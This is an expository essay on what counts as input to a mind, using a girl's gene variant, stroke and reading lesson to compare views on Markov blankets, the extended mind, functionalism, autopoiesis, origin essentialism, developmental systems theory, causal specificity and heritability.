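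But if the teacher strictly alternates the two cards, the girl's plasticity is zero even if she reads every card correctly, just as the nurse's was when chance played no part in the patient's drug levels. The paper acknowledges that this may seem puzzling and suggests measuring the influence on an agent's internal state instead of its actions, which would help with agents that can't remember everything they have seen.

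Since agents and environments are formally interchangeable, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. The teacher's power over the girl's answers equals, in bits, the girl's openness to the teacher's cards. The paper also proves that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can't both be at their maximum over the same stretch of time. With two cards and two possible answers, the girl's plasticity and empowerment can add up to at most about one bit per round. If the cards fully determine her answers, her answers can't influence the cards.

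The paper speculates that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. In the coin game, nothing the girl says affects the next card, so her empowerment is zero and she would not count as an agent, though most people would still say she was reading. In any ordinary classroom, she would have some empowerment because the teacher reacts to her mistakes.

Under these measures, the lesson is input because the girl observes it and her later acts depend on it. The gene variant helps determine which function from past signals to actions the girl is, but it is not an observation.

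Whether the stroke counts as input depends on which observations we list as possible. If the list contains only sights and sounds, the stroke replaced one function with another and was not input. But if we added "blood flowing" and "blood blocked" to the list, the clot would be an observation, and since her later acts depend on it, it would add to her plasticity just as a lesson does. Someone who finds this absurd could restrict the list to what comes through the senses. That seems sensible, but then the answer comes from the restriction rather than the measure.

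### Markov blankets

Some researchers have hoped that statistics could find the edge without such a list. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for a set of variables that shields another variable from everything else. If we know the state of the blanket, nothing outside it tells us any more about the variable inside:

P(X | blanket, everything else) = P(X | blanket).

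In a diagram of causes, the blanket of X contains the direct causes of X, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose light from a card affects the girl's eyes, her eyes affect the part of her brain that reads, and that part affects her voice. A sore throat affects her voice too. The blanket of the reading part consists of her eyes, her voice and her throat. The throat is included because a hoarse answer may come from a sore throat or from an unsure reader, and knowing about the throat helps us tell which. Once we know the state of all three, we can learn nothing more about the reading part by looking at the card.

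The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses the Markov blanket to locate the mind. Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* quotes him as saying that the mind begins where the senses deliver their input and ends where predictions about movement leave it, mainly in the spinal cord. Even the rest of the body is outside the mind. The mind knows what lies beyond the blanket only through its effects on the blanket, so it could not distinguish two causes that produced the same signals.

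Clark accepts that organisms have Markov blankets but denies that the mathematics determines which one is the edge of the mind. A cell, an organ and a whole body each have a blanket. An organism also doesn't keep the same blanket for life. When a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, it moves and feeds differently, and no single blanket persists through the change, but we don't usually say that the caterpillar died.

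Clark gives the example of a study in which David Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that this slowed their reading of emotional sentences. The face might be part of the process of understanding such a sentence, or it might only supply input to it. We could ask instead whether the face is inside the mind's Markov blanket, but Clark points out that this rephrases the question without bringing us closer to an answer.

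The girl's stroke raises another problem for drawing the agent's edge at the senses. Blood affects a nerve cell directly, without going through a sense organ, so by Pearl's definition the blood supply belongs to the Markov blanket of the cells it feeds. In a healthy child the supply hardly varies, so it adds little to our predictions and we can leave it out, but we can't do that when a clot stops it. Hohwy could fairly reply that he is describing minds in working order, but then his boundary was never meant to classify a stroke.

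### Notebooks and drawn paths

Hohwy and Clark also disagree about whether a mind can include things outside the body. In 1998, Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that it can, a claim known as the extended mind. They imagined a man named Otto who keeps in a notebook the kind of facts that other people remember. They argued that the entries can count among his standing beliefs, which are beliefs a person holds even when not thinking about them.

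One of Hohwy's three objections starts from his view that the brain works by predicting its signals and reducing its errors. He doubts that a notebook plays any part in this. Clark replies that not every part of a mind has to do the predicting. He imagines aliens whose brains store exact pictures and do nothing with them until they are needed. We would surely count those pictures as part of the aliens' minds, although they are as inert as a page in a notebook.

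Hohwy also asks where an extended mind would end and what would lie beyond it. Clark answers that if the notebook contains an address, the building at that address is outside the system of man and notebook. He compares the notebook to a spider's web, which is outside the spider's body but part of the system that keeps the spider alive.

Finally, Hohwy objects that the notebook would be outside one boundary and inside another, which gives us two overlapping agents instead of one. Clark replies that a single agent can redraw its boundaries over time. For example, a person's spectacles are part of how she sees while she wears them, but they are an object in her surroundings when she has lost them.

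On Clark's view, the same thing can be input to an agent at first and part of the agent later. Suppose the girl has an alphabet chart above her desk. At first she gets input from it, but if she relies on it for years, it might become part of her. Something similar happens with ordinary memory. The rule about s and h was input on the morning of the lesson, and by the time she was ten it was part of how she read.

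But a thing can serve as memory without being part of the agent. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees a different observation came earlier. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded down knows that she once saw that page unfolded. The researchers prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be dropped without worsening predictions of the next observation.

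Martin and colleagues also tested learning programs that had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. When the shortest path was visible, a program with 16 adjustable weights for each action collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. This could be because the path showed the program where to go, which differs from helping it remember where it had been. Another experiment comes closer to testing memory, because the path appeared as the agent moved, and they report that the path reduced the capacity needed there too. They count the path as part of the environment throughout, and in one example they count a robot's camera as part of it too. So we can explain how outside objects reduce the need for memory without accepting Clark's view of the mind.

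### What would count as input to any mind?

All of these rules assume that we can recognise an input. Functionalism is the view that a mental state such as pain is defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, so a functionalist has to say what counts as an input. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, argues that every way of doing so excludes some minds or includes things that have none.

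If we describe inputs physically, as light and sound reaching the eyes and ears, the girl's lesson counts as input, but a blind child who learns the same spelling rule in braille has received none. We can add touch, but Block can always imagine another creature that the description leaves out, such as one that communicates by magnetic fields. Describing inputs as impulses in nerve cells excludes anything without nerve cells, including machines. Writing a separate description for every species doesn't help either, because we still wouldn't know what all the creatures that feel pain have in common.

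If we instead label inputs only by number, and require only that they have the right causal relations to each other and to everything else, far too many systems count as having minds. Block imagines a rich man who gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its flows of money so that they relate to each other exactly as his own mental states do. Block thinks the economy obviously would not have a mind.

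He adds the case of a person so badly burned that she communicates by varying her brain's electrical activity in Morse code. Others might answer by stimulating her brain directly. Her brain would then be part of her input and output devices. If mental states can exist in indefinitely many physical forms, as functionalists believe, then inputs and outputs can too, and no physical description will cover them all. Functionalists can't use mental terms like "reading" instead, because those are what they are trying to explain.

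Block presents this as a burden-of-proof argument, not a refutation of functionalism. One reply would be to describe inputs by the differences a system can respond to. A child who reads print and a child who reads braille can both distinguish "sh" from "th", so both could have received the same lesson. This reply handles the braille case but not the Bolivia case, because the rich man could make Bolivia's money respond to the same differences. It may still be good enough for comparing the girl with another child, since we already agree that both have minds.

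The physical description excludes the stroke. Block writes in a note that explaining how a blow to the head takes away someone's language means going down from psychology to neuroscience, much as a biologist turns to physics to explain how cosmic rays cause mutations. On this view, the stroke belongs to a different level of explanation from the lesson and isn't just an unusual kind of message. The numbered description has no such restriction, so a blood clot could be "input 3".

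### Living systems

The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana drew the edge of a living system according to how it maintains itself. A cell makes proteins and other molecules, and those molecules carry out the processes that make more of them. In *Biology of Cognition* (1970), Maturana argued that this circular organisation makes a living system a unit, and that anything outside the organisation is external to the system.

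Maturana and his fellow biologist Francisco Varela later claimed that living systems have no inputs, only perturbations. A perturbation is an outside event that triggers a change in a system, while the system's own structure determines what the change will be. Maturana was already close to this view in 1970, when he questioned what it means to say that the sense organs "gather information" and argued that knowledge can't pass from one person to another, because the listener has to create it.

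He also distinguished an organism's niche from its environment. The niche is everything the organism can interact with, while the environment is what an observer can interact with and treats as the organism's surroundings. Before the girl can tell letters apart, the "sh" on a card is part of the environment her teacher sees but not part of the girl's niche.

This rule gives the clearest answer about the gene variant. Maturana includes nucleic acids, such as DNA, in the circular process, so the variant has been part of the girl since she was a single cell. (Developmental systems theorists would object to giving DNA any special place in that process.)

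The stroke was internal or external depending on which living system is considered. The clot formed within the girl's own circular organisation, so it was internal to her. But each of her nerve cells is also a living system, and the cells lost something they needed from outside. Maturana expected this kind of layering, since he described bees as systems made of cells and a society of bees as a system made of bees. He also held that a living system disintegrates when the conditions it depends on fail, as happened to these cells.

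The claim that the lesson was not input is harder to accept, because the teacher determined which rule the girl learned, even though her brain determined what she could learn from the lesson. Any machine also responds according to its own structure. Block describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. If you put in a dime, you get a Coke, but if somebody has already put in a nickel, you get a Coke and a nickel back. The effect of the dime depends on the state of the machine, and we still call the dime an input. So if "perturbation" means only that the receiver helps to determine the effect, coins are perturbations too, and the term doesn't distinguish living things from vending machines.

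Later writers in the "enactive" tradition, which explains the mind through the activity of a living body, add another argument. *Living Systems* (Villalobos and Ward, 2015) discusses the version by the philosopher Evan Thompson, who denies that living systems convert "input instructions into output products". He contrasts them with a cash machine, which people control from outside. Following the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he points out that an animal's movements help determine what reaches its senses, which in turn helps determine its next movement. When the girl reads, each jump of her eyes along the line selects the letters she will see next. It would be just as correct to say that her movements cause her sensations as the reverse.

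Villalobos and Ward agree that the process is a loop with no starting point of its own, but they see nothing wrong with an observer choosing one. So the argument shows that "input" isn't a fixed stage in the loop, not that there is no input. The argument also doesn't fit the newborn girl's stroke, which didn't depend on where she was looking.

Villalobos and Ward object more strongly to Thompson's further claim that the loop makes the organism a self, for which some things in the world are good and others bad. They argue that purposes and values do not follow from a circular process, and that Maturana's original theory did without them. They accept that there might be other grounds for believing in such purposes. Even if there are no such grounds, the circular organisation could still mark the edge of a living thing, but we would need a further reason to think it marks the edge of a mind.

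### The three events under each rule

Jiang and Abel and colleagues show what depends on the line without saying where to put it, so the table leaves them out.

| Rule | Gene variant | Stroke | Reading lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is only what it can change at will | In the environment | In the environment, where it changes the results of her actions; no place for damage to the part that chooses | Input |
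| Input is what the agent observes and its acts depend on | Part of what makes her the agent she is | Input only if the list of observations includes her blood supply | Input |
| The mind has a Markov blanket at the senses | Inside | Affects the inside without passing through the senses | Input |
| The mind can extend to things it relies on | Inside | Depends on which blanket we choose | Input at first, though a chart she relies on may become part of her |
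| Inputs are light and sound | Not input | Not input | Input, unless it is in braille |
| Inputs are anything with the right causal relations | Could be input | Could be input | Input |
| A living system is whatever its circular organisation includes | Inside | Inside the girl but outside her nerve cells | A perturbation |

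## Are inherited genes input to a mind or part of what receives it?

The girl had to exist before anyone could give her a book, but she did not exist before she had her genes. So although people say she got her gene variant from her father, it may never have been input to her. It may instead be part of what receives the input.

### The recipient argument

One argument for this has three premises:

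1. Something can be input to a mind only if the mind exists when it arrives.
2. The variant arrived at conception.
3. At conception the girl was a single cell, without a mind.

It follows that the variant was not input to her mind.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about luck. John Rawls described people's talents as the result of a natural lottery, and critics objected that a lottery needs ticket holders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutive Luck* explains that we call a lottery winner lucky because the same person could have lost. A lottery for a person's essential properties seems to need "bare selves" who exist before they have any properties, an idea that may not make sense. If it doesn't, no one already existed at conception to receive a genome.

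Upbringing is different from genetic inheritance. *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* discusses the identical twins Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe, born in Trinidad in 1933. Their parents separated soon afterwards, and their mother took Stöhr to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth. Yufe stayed in Trinidad with their father, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli Navy. The paper imagines that the parents tossed a coin to decide which boy went where. Each could have had the other's childhood, because both already existed. A coin toss could not have assigned them their genes in this way, because they did not exist before they had those genes.

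Few people think a single cell has a mind, but some believe in souls that don't depend on a particular body. Kahn (2025) points out in *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* that if souls can swap bodies, the same soul could have been joined to a different embryo. Someone who believes this can reject the recipient argument, because the soul was there to receive the genome.

The premise about timing is more doubtful. A letter written to a child before she is born becomes input to her mind when she opens it years later. Genes also have effects long after conception. Nerve cells make proteins from them throughout life, and rats often fail to form lasting memories if researchers block the production of new proteins. The girl's variant may therefore affect how she learns at ten, when she certainly has a mind.

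A defender can answer that the letter reaches its reader through her eyes, while the protein becomes part of the cells she reads with. The variant also stays the same from day to day, so it is a parameter, like the rate at which the patient's kidneys removed the drug.

But doctors can now change some of these parameters. Children with AADC deficiency, a rare inherited disease, can't make enough dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. Surgeons can infuse a virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene into the child's brain. The faulty copies remain, but some brain cells start making the missing enzyme, which they need to produce dopamine. The child already has a mind, and the new gene comes from outside and affects what the child does afterwards, so it is input in the broad sense, even though it doesn't arrive through the senses. It then becomes part of the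 cells that respond to other input.

The recipient argument therefore works for genes that were there from conception, but not for every gene a person will ever have.

### Could she have had different genes?

Some people draw the stronger conclusion that the genome is part of *who* receives the input. They can appeal to the philosopher Saul Kripke. In a passage that Kahn quotes, Kripke accepts that Queen Elizabeth could have become a pauper, but finds it hard to imagine her being born of different parents. He concludes that "anything coming from a different origin would not be this object", a view called origin essentialism.

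An argument for it starts by supposing that the girl grew from one egg and sperm, and that a boy called Ben could have grown from a completely different pair. Both children could have lived, and they would have been two people. If any child who grew from the second pair would have to be Ben, then the girl could not have grown from it, because she isn't Ben.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Origin Essentialism* gives a version of this argument for tables made from different pieces of wood, and explains why the last premise is hard to defend. The same wood could have been made into a folding table instead of a pedestal table. Even if we specify the design, a carpenter could replace every piece of a table over the years and then build a second table from the discarded wood, so that both tables had the same original material and design. Identical twins raise a similar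 problem. They grow from one fertilised egg, so an egg and a sperm don't always determine a single child.

Even if Kripke is right, his thesis is about an egg and a sperm, not the DNA sequence inside them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Origin Essentialism* (2014) points out that identical twins have the same genes but are different people, so having a certain genome isn't enough to make someone this girl. It doesn't seem to be necessary either. Kahn imagines a doctor joining an egg and a sperm in a dish, and a duplicate Earth where everything is the same until one letter mutates in a stretch of DNA that does nothing. He finds it implausible that this mutation would make the two embryos different individuals.

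The girl's variant has an effect, so Kahn's example doesn't quite cover it. Suppose her father has one copy of the variant and one ordinary copy, so that about half of his sperm carry the variant. If a sperm without it had reached the egg first, Kripke would say that a different child would have been born. But if the variant had mutated back to the ordinary version in the sperm she came from, she would have been born without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that genetically determined features can vary independently of a person's origin, because genes can change before or after conception. So Kripke's thesis can be true without making the variant essential to her.

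If she would have been the same person with one letter of DNA changed, the same seems true of a second letter, and a third, until nothing of the original sequence is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to the same puzzle about a table and its molecules. Nathan Salmon denies that whatever could have been possible is in fact possible. A table could have started with slightly different wood, and if it had, it might have been able to start with wood that the actual table could not. Graeme Forbes treats the limit as vague, like the number of grains that make a heap. The girl's case doesn't depend on which of them is right, because her variant is only one small difference.

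Kahn doubts that even the particular egg and sperm are essential. In one fertility treatment, a doctor injects a single sperm into an egg with a syringe. Kahn argues that if the causes of an embryo's origin determine which embryo it is, the particular syringe should matter too, which is absurd. He also imagines a doctor who moves the genetic material from one sperm into another that has been emptied, then fertilises the egg with the second sperm. He thinks the embryo would be the same one the first sperm would have produced, because the second sperm only carries the material. These arguments rely on Kahn's intuitions, and a reader who doesn't share them can keep Kripke's view. Kahn concludes only that nobody has adequately defended the claim that a person could not have had other parents.

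Something can be essential to a person without being part of her. If Kripke is right, the girl could not have existed without her parents, but they are not part of her. The better reason for counting the variant as part of her is that her cells contain and use it. "Her genome" is itself a simplification, because, as Kahn notes, red blood cells have no genetic code and white blood cells differ widely in theirs.

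### Genes and surroundings as resources

Developmental systems theory, developed by Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, treats genes as one of many resources an organism needs to grow. In *Varieties of Parity*, Stegmann (2012) calls it a fairly loose set of views, but says that one central theme is that organisms inherit much more than DNA. The theory's proponents usually defend causal parity, the thesis that genes have no privileged causal role in development.

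The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If genes are the program for a mind and everything else is input or raw material, then genes must do something in development that nothing else does.
2. Whatever people propose as this special contribution, either other factors make it too or genes don't make it.
3. Therefore neither genes nor surroundings are simply the program or simply the input.

One proposal is that genes make the difference between one child and another. Children with phenylketonuria have inherited a fault that stops them from properly breaking down phenylalanine, which is found in most protein. On an ordinary diet they are likely to become severely intellectually disabled, but if they start a special diet soon after birth, they usually develop normally. So the gene makes the difference when we compare children on an ordinary diet, but the diet makes the difference when all the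 children compared have the faulty gene.

Another proposal is that only genes pass from parent to child. Griffiths and Gray answer that a bird may build a nest, maintain one that an earlier generation built, or live where trees already have holes. In all three cases the chicks reliably get a place to grow, and evolution may explain why.

If information is only whatever lets us predict something else, an organism's environment can carry information about how it will turn out, as its genes do. In many turtle species, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. We can therefore predict a turtle's sex from the temperature, just as we can usually predict a baby's from its chromosomes.

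The philosopher Philip Kitcher complained that the theory gives researchers nothing they can use. *Fearless Vampire Conservator* replies that there is a substantial research tradition behind it. Neven Sesardić, another philosopher, objects that experiments have to settle how much causes depend on each other. Lung cancer has many interacting causes, but smoking still raises the risk. Plants given a certain bacterial gene poison the caterpillars that eat them, and Sesardić takes this to show that a gene's effect need not always depend on everything else.

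A defender of parity can accept both of his examples, because parity doesn't require every cause to have an equally large or reliable effect. The second premise has a bigger gap. It covers proposals only one at a time, so genes might still differ from other factors by doing several of these things together, or by doing one of them much more.

Parity also makes it harder to say what counts as input. Corris, in *An Enactive-Developmental Systems Framing of Cognizing Systems*, argues that an organism and its environment are not strictly separate, because together they make up a developmental system. If that system includes the girl, her food and her school, nothing in an ordinary childhood enters it from outside, and the reading lesson is no more an input than the gene variant. Corris does not draw this conclusion, and she still needs some boundary between inside and outside, because she describes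 organisms as taking in material from the external environment and maintaining themselves as units.

Even if parity is true, it doesn't make a gene like a lesson. The argument from phenylketonuria puts a gene on a par with a diet. Both affect how well a child can learn, but neither teaches her anything about s and h.

### Information from ancestors

One could instead say that the genome is itself a kind of message. Biologists use the language of messages in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* lists the ideas that genes code for whole traits, including complicated behaviour, and that development carries out a program stored in the genes. A more modest use concerns proteins. The order of letters in DNA helps determine the order in RNA, which determines the order of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. According to the encyclopedia, even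 this use of "coding" is somewhat controversial.

The biologist John Maynard Smith and the philosopher Nicholas Shea defend a richer kind of genetic information, which depends on natural selection. Suppose that foxes in a cold country survive more often if they have a gene variant for thick fur. After many generations, nearly all the foxes have it because the winters were cold. The argument also assumes that something carries information about a condition if selection kept it because it suited that condition and if development uses it to produce a suitable result. On that assumption, the foxes' genes carry information about the winters their ancestors lived through.

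This is more than being able to predict one thing from another, because a message can be wrong. If the climate warms, the cubs will still grow thick fur, and the information in their genes will be out of date. The temperature of a turtle's nest can't be wrong about anything. Shea offers his account as a friendly amendment to developmental systems theory, since factors other than genes might also carry inherited information. But it supports only a weaker kind of parity, in which some developmental resources are on a par with genes and others are not.

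The girl's variant is a poor example of such a message. If it began as a copying error in her grandfather, selection has had hardly any chance to keep or remove it, so it carries no information about her ancestors' surroundings. It still affects how her nerve cells grow. The theory works better for the genes she shares with her classmates than for this variant.

If the genome is a message, the obvious reader is the cell. Its molecular machinery works through copies of the DNA three letters at a time and makes a different protein if the letters are different. We could also say that the lineage, meaning the whole line of ancestors and descendants, received information from cold winters, because they changed which variants were common among the foxes. But each cub is built by its own cells, not by the lineage.

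The mind is the least likely reader, because the girl can't consult her genes and knows nothing about their sequence unless a laboratory tells her. A defender could reply that she gets the message in another form. Perhaps selection favoured ancestors who paid attention to faces, and so she was born with a tendency to look at them. This inductive bias could have the same effect as a lesson about faces. Her behaviour alone might not show whether she inherited the bias or learned it soon after birth, just as a blood test at three o'clock couldn't show which patient had taken the dose.

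Still, inherited information can have the same effect as a lesson without being one. Suppose a man reads a set of instructions and builds a radio from them. The instructions determine which stations the radio can pick up, but the radio never receives them as it receives a broadcast. Similarly, inherited information about faces helps to build a mind that then looks at faces, so it is part of the mind's initial state when the first face appears.

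Some philosophers of biology prefer a narrower idea of information, one that doesn't include facts about ancestral winters. In *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, Stotz and Griffiths take theirs from Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. For Crick, information meant whatever determines the exact order of the building blocks in a protein. They argue that genes contain information in this sense, but that epigenetic factors do too. For example, a cell can cut a length of RNA and join the pieces in different ways, making different proteins from the same gene. The DNA then determines only part of the order, and we can ask how much.

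### Dials and switches

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, holds that one thing causes another if changing the first, while leaving other routes of influence alone, would change the second. He calls a cause more specific when it controls its effect more finely. A radio's tuning dial and power switch both affect what we hear, but the dial is more specific because it selects among many stations, while the switch only turns the sound on or off.

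Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turn this idea into a number. They measure the mutual information between interventions on a cause C and its effect E:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

H(E) is our uncertainty about the effect before we know how somebody has set the cause, and H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. H(E) = −Σ p(e)·log₂ p(e), summed over all possible outcomes. The hat on C means that somebody sets the cause instead of observing it. We can predict a storm from a barometer, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle scores zero.

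Suppose a dial has four equally likely settings and each gives a different station. Before we know the setting, each station has a probability of 1/4, so H(E) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once we know the setting, no uncertainty is left, so the dial scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has two outcomes, so it scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

| Cause | Score |
|---|---|
| Dial with four equally likely settings and four stations | 2 bits |
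| The same dial when two settings give the same station | 1.5 bits |
| Switch that is equally likely to be on or off | 1 bit |
| Four-station dial that stays on one setting 97% of the time and on each of the others 1% of the time | 0.24 bits |

The last dial has the same mechanism as the first, but it scores lower on specificity than the switch because people hardly ever turn it. Griffiths and colleagues stress that specificity is not well defined until we say how probable each state of the cause is.

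They apply the measure to coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA, the copy of a gene from which a cell makes protein. In an even simpler model, a gene has four equally likely versions, each of which gives a different RNA. The enzyme that copies the gene is present with probability q, and without it the cell makes no RNA. The gene scores 2q bits, because its version matters only when the enzyme is present. The enzyme scores −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q) bits, because it determines only whether the cell makes RNA.

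| How often the enzyme is present | Gene's score (bits) | Enzyme's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| 30% of the time | 0.6 | 0.88 |

The cell needs both the gene and the enzyme in every row, so a defender of parity is right that neither could make RNA alone. But they don't always play the same role. When the enzyme is nearly always present, the gene determines which RNA the cell makes and the enzyme makes little difference. When the enzyme is often missing, it can make as much difference as the gene, or more.

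People can still disagree about which probabilities to use. The philosopher Marcel Weber has proposed comparing causes only under biologically normal interventions. That would rule out comparisons in which an experimenter keeps removing an enzyme that healthy cells always have. The restriction seems sensible for studying how cells usually work, but less sensible for explaining a disease in which the enzyme is missing.

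How well DNA scores also depends on what we compare. A nerve cell and a liver cell in the same girl have almost the same DNA, so DNA scores close to zero as an explanation of the differences between them. The set of genes switched on in each cell explains much more. If we compare the girl with her classmates, DNA varies and can score higher. So genes are sometimes the most specific causes of a difference and sometimes among the least specific, which supports parity in one respect. The distinction between fine control and mere switching is real, but it doesn't coincide with the distinction between genes and everything else.

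Some genes work like switches. Biologists have made fruit flies grow eyes on their legs by switching on a single gene there. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) considers cases like this, in which a simple signal, such as the presence of one protein, starts the development of an entire body part. Biologists call such a cause "permissive" rather than "instructive", and the paper uses measures of specificity to examine the distinction. The complexity of an eye need not come from the signal that started its growth.

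There is also a second idea that people call specificity. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that the term covers at least two concepts and that most attempts to measure it capture only one of them. We might care about how many differences a cause can control, or about whether each state of the cause goes with exactly one state of the effect. The measure in Bourrat's title adds up the uncertainty that remains in both directions:

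H(C | E) + H(E | C).

The four-station dial and the on-off switch both score zero here, because in each case we can work out the setting from the result and the result from the setting. They are equally specific in this sense, although the dial controls twice as many bits as the switch.

The three events in the girl's life show that specificity is little help in deciding what counts as input to a mind. If her father was equally likely to pass on the variant or the ordinary version, that difference can score at most 1 bit. If her teacher was equally likely to teach any of four sounds for "sh", and she always learned the one she was taught, the lesson scores 2 bits. A clot that was equally likely to block any of four arteries, with a different effect on her reading in each case, would also score 2 bits, but nobody would call it a lesson for that reason.

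A low score doesn't mean that a cause is unimportant either. If only one child in a thousand has the variant, it can score no more than about 0.01 bits across all of the children, even if it makes an enormous difference to the few who have it. (Geneticists who estimate the share of a trait that is due to genes are measuring something else again.)

### Input to development and input to a mind

These arguments often conflate two kinds of input. Input to an organism's development is anything that enters the organism and affects how it grows. Input to a mind, in the narrower sense the recipient argument requires, reaches an existing mind through a channel such as the senses.

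The egg that became the girl existed before the sperm reached it. The sperm brought her father's variant into that cell from outside, and the variant affected everything that grew from the cell. So something did exist at conception to receive the variant, although it was a cell and not a mind. The recipient argument therefore holds if it is only about minds, but it can't be used to show that genes are not input to anything.

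Parity is more convincing as a claim about development. The variant, the iodine in the girl's food and the blood supply to her brain all affected how her brain grew, and without a further reason it would be arbitrary to call one of them the program and the others the data. That doesn't make them equivalent to what she sees on a page. Too little iodine might have made any rule harder for her to learn, but no amount of it could have determined which sound she gave to "sh".

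We can also still describe genes as inherited information that cells read. Her ancestors' surroundings influenced which genes she got, and the cells that built her brain used those genes. Someone who says that evolution *taught* her to look at faces is using "taught" loosely, because the process that left her with this tendency was over before she could learn anything. It is fair to say that evolution contributed to her mind, in the sense that it influenced how her mind was built.

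Causal specificity can be measured for both kinds of input, since the calculation requires only a cause, an effect and some probabilities. But the score depends on which effect we choose. The teacher's choice among four rules scores 2 bits if the effect is what the girl says when she sees "sh". It scores zero if the effect is the order of amino acids in one of her proteins, because no spelling rule can change that order. A mutation can change it, but she could not have learned the rule from a mutation alone.

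The same event can be input to both development and a mind. When a baby learns its mother's voice in the womb, the sound also affects the growth of the cells used for hearing. The reading lesson taught the girl a rule and also changed connections in her brain. Gene therapy is harder to classify because, like an injury, it changes an existing mind without giving it anything to see or hear. The inherited variant was input to the girl's development, and by the time she had a mind, it was already in the cells her mind depended on.

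## Can the shares of genes, surroundings and chance in a mind be measured?

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation within a population that is due to genetic differences between the members. People often say that intelligence is, for example, 60% genetic, and the figure they give is normally a heritability. It describes the population, so it doesn't mean that 60% of each person's intelligence was in place before she was taught anything.

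Variation here means variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives before adding complications, the variance of a trait has a genetic part and an environmental part:

V_P = V_G + V_E

heritability = V_G / V_P.

Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share nearly all of their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same extent, doubling the difference between their correlations gives the heritability. In the encyclopedia's example, the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, so the heritability is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. This figure describes variation in height across a group, so it doesn't mean that 136 cm of a 170 cm woman's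 height comes from her genes.

A trait can depend heavily on genes and still have a low heritability. Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, gives the example of fingers. People normally grow five on each hand because of their genes, but most differences in number come from accidents and problems in the womb, so the heritability is almost certainly very low. A trait can also have a high heritability without being produced by genes. Wearing earrings had a high heritability when only women wore them, because the difference between wearers and non-wearers followed a difference in chromosomes.

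### Two genotypes and two classrooms

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, asked when it makes sense to divide a result between its causes. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can count the bricks each man laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought genes and surroundings are like the second pair.

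Invented reading scores show how this affects heritability. Half of the children in a town have genotype (genetic makeup) A and half have genotype B. Half of each group learn in a quiet classroom and half in a busy one.

| | Quiet classroom | Busy classroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Genotype B | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Both genotypes average 15, and so do both classrooms, so neither factor has a statistical main effect. But both factors matter to every child in the town, because switching either her classroom or her genotype would change her score by 10 points.

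Every child is 5 points from the mean, so the variance is 25. The usual method splits each child's distance from the mean into parts for her genotype, her classroom and the interaction between the two, plus a remainder. For an A child in the quiet classroom, this gives −5 = 0 + 0 − 5 + 0. The interaction accounts for all the variance, and the heritability is zero.

The shares change if we move the children around, even though each combination of genotype and classroom still gives the same score.

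| Town | Genotype's share | Classroom's share | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the children have each genotype, and half are in each classroom | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% of each genotype are in the quiet classroom | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| All of the children are in the quiet classroom | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% of the children have genotype A, and half are in each classroom | 0% | 64% | 36% |

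In the second town, A children average 11 and B children average 19. Each average is 4 points from the mean of 15, so the genetic variance is 16, which is 64% of the total variance of 25. A researcher who studied only the third town would conclude that reading is entirely genetic, but moving an A child to the busy classroom would double her score.

Lewontin also criticised a popular explanation of genetic variance, found in the work of the psychologist Arthur Jensen, as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same surroundings. In the first town the genetic variance is zero, so by this explanation the children should not vary once they are all in the quiet classroom, but the variance is still 25. Lewontin points out that in other cases, making the surroundings equal would increase the variance.

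He allows one exception, in which the effects of genes and surroundings simply add together. Suppose one genotype always adds 2 points to a child's score and one school always adds 4. We can then measure both effects in any town and use them to predict scores in another. But the shares still vary from town to town. If half the children have each genotype and half attend each school, the genetic variance is 1 and the environmental variance is 4, so genes account for 20% of the total. If nine in ten children of each genotype attend the better school, the environmental variance falls to 1.44 and the genetic share rises to 41%.

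Lewontin argues that genes and surroundings often interact strongly, citing data on fruit-fly larvae that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky raised at three temperatures. A few genetic types survived poorly at every temperature, but many did better than others at one temperature and worse at another. Nobody can do this experiment on people, because it requires raising many genetically identical people in different conditions.

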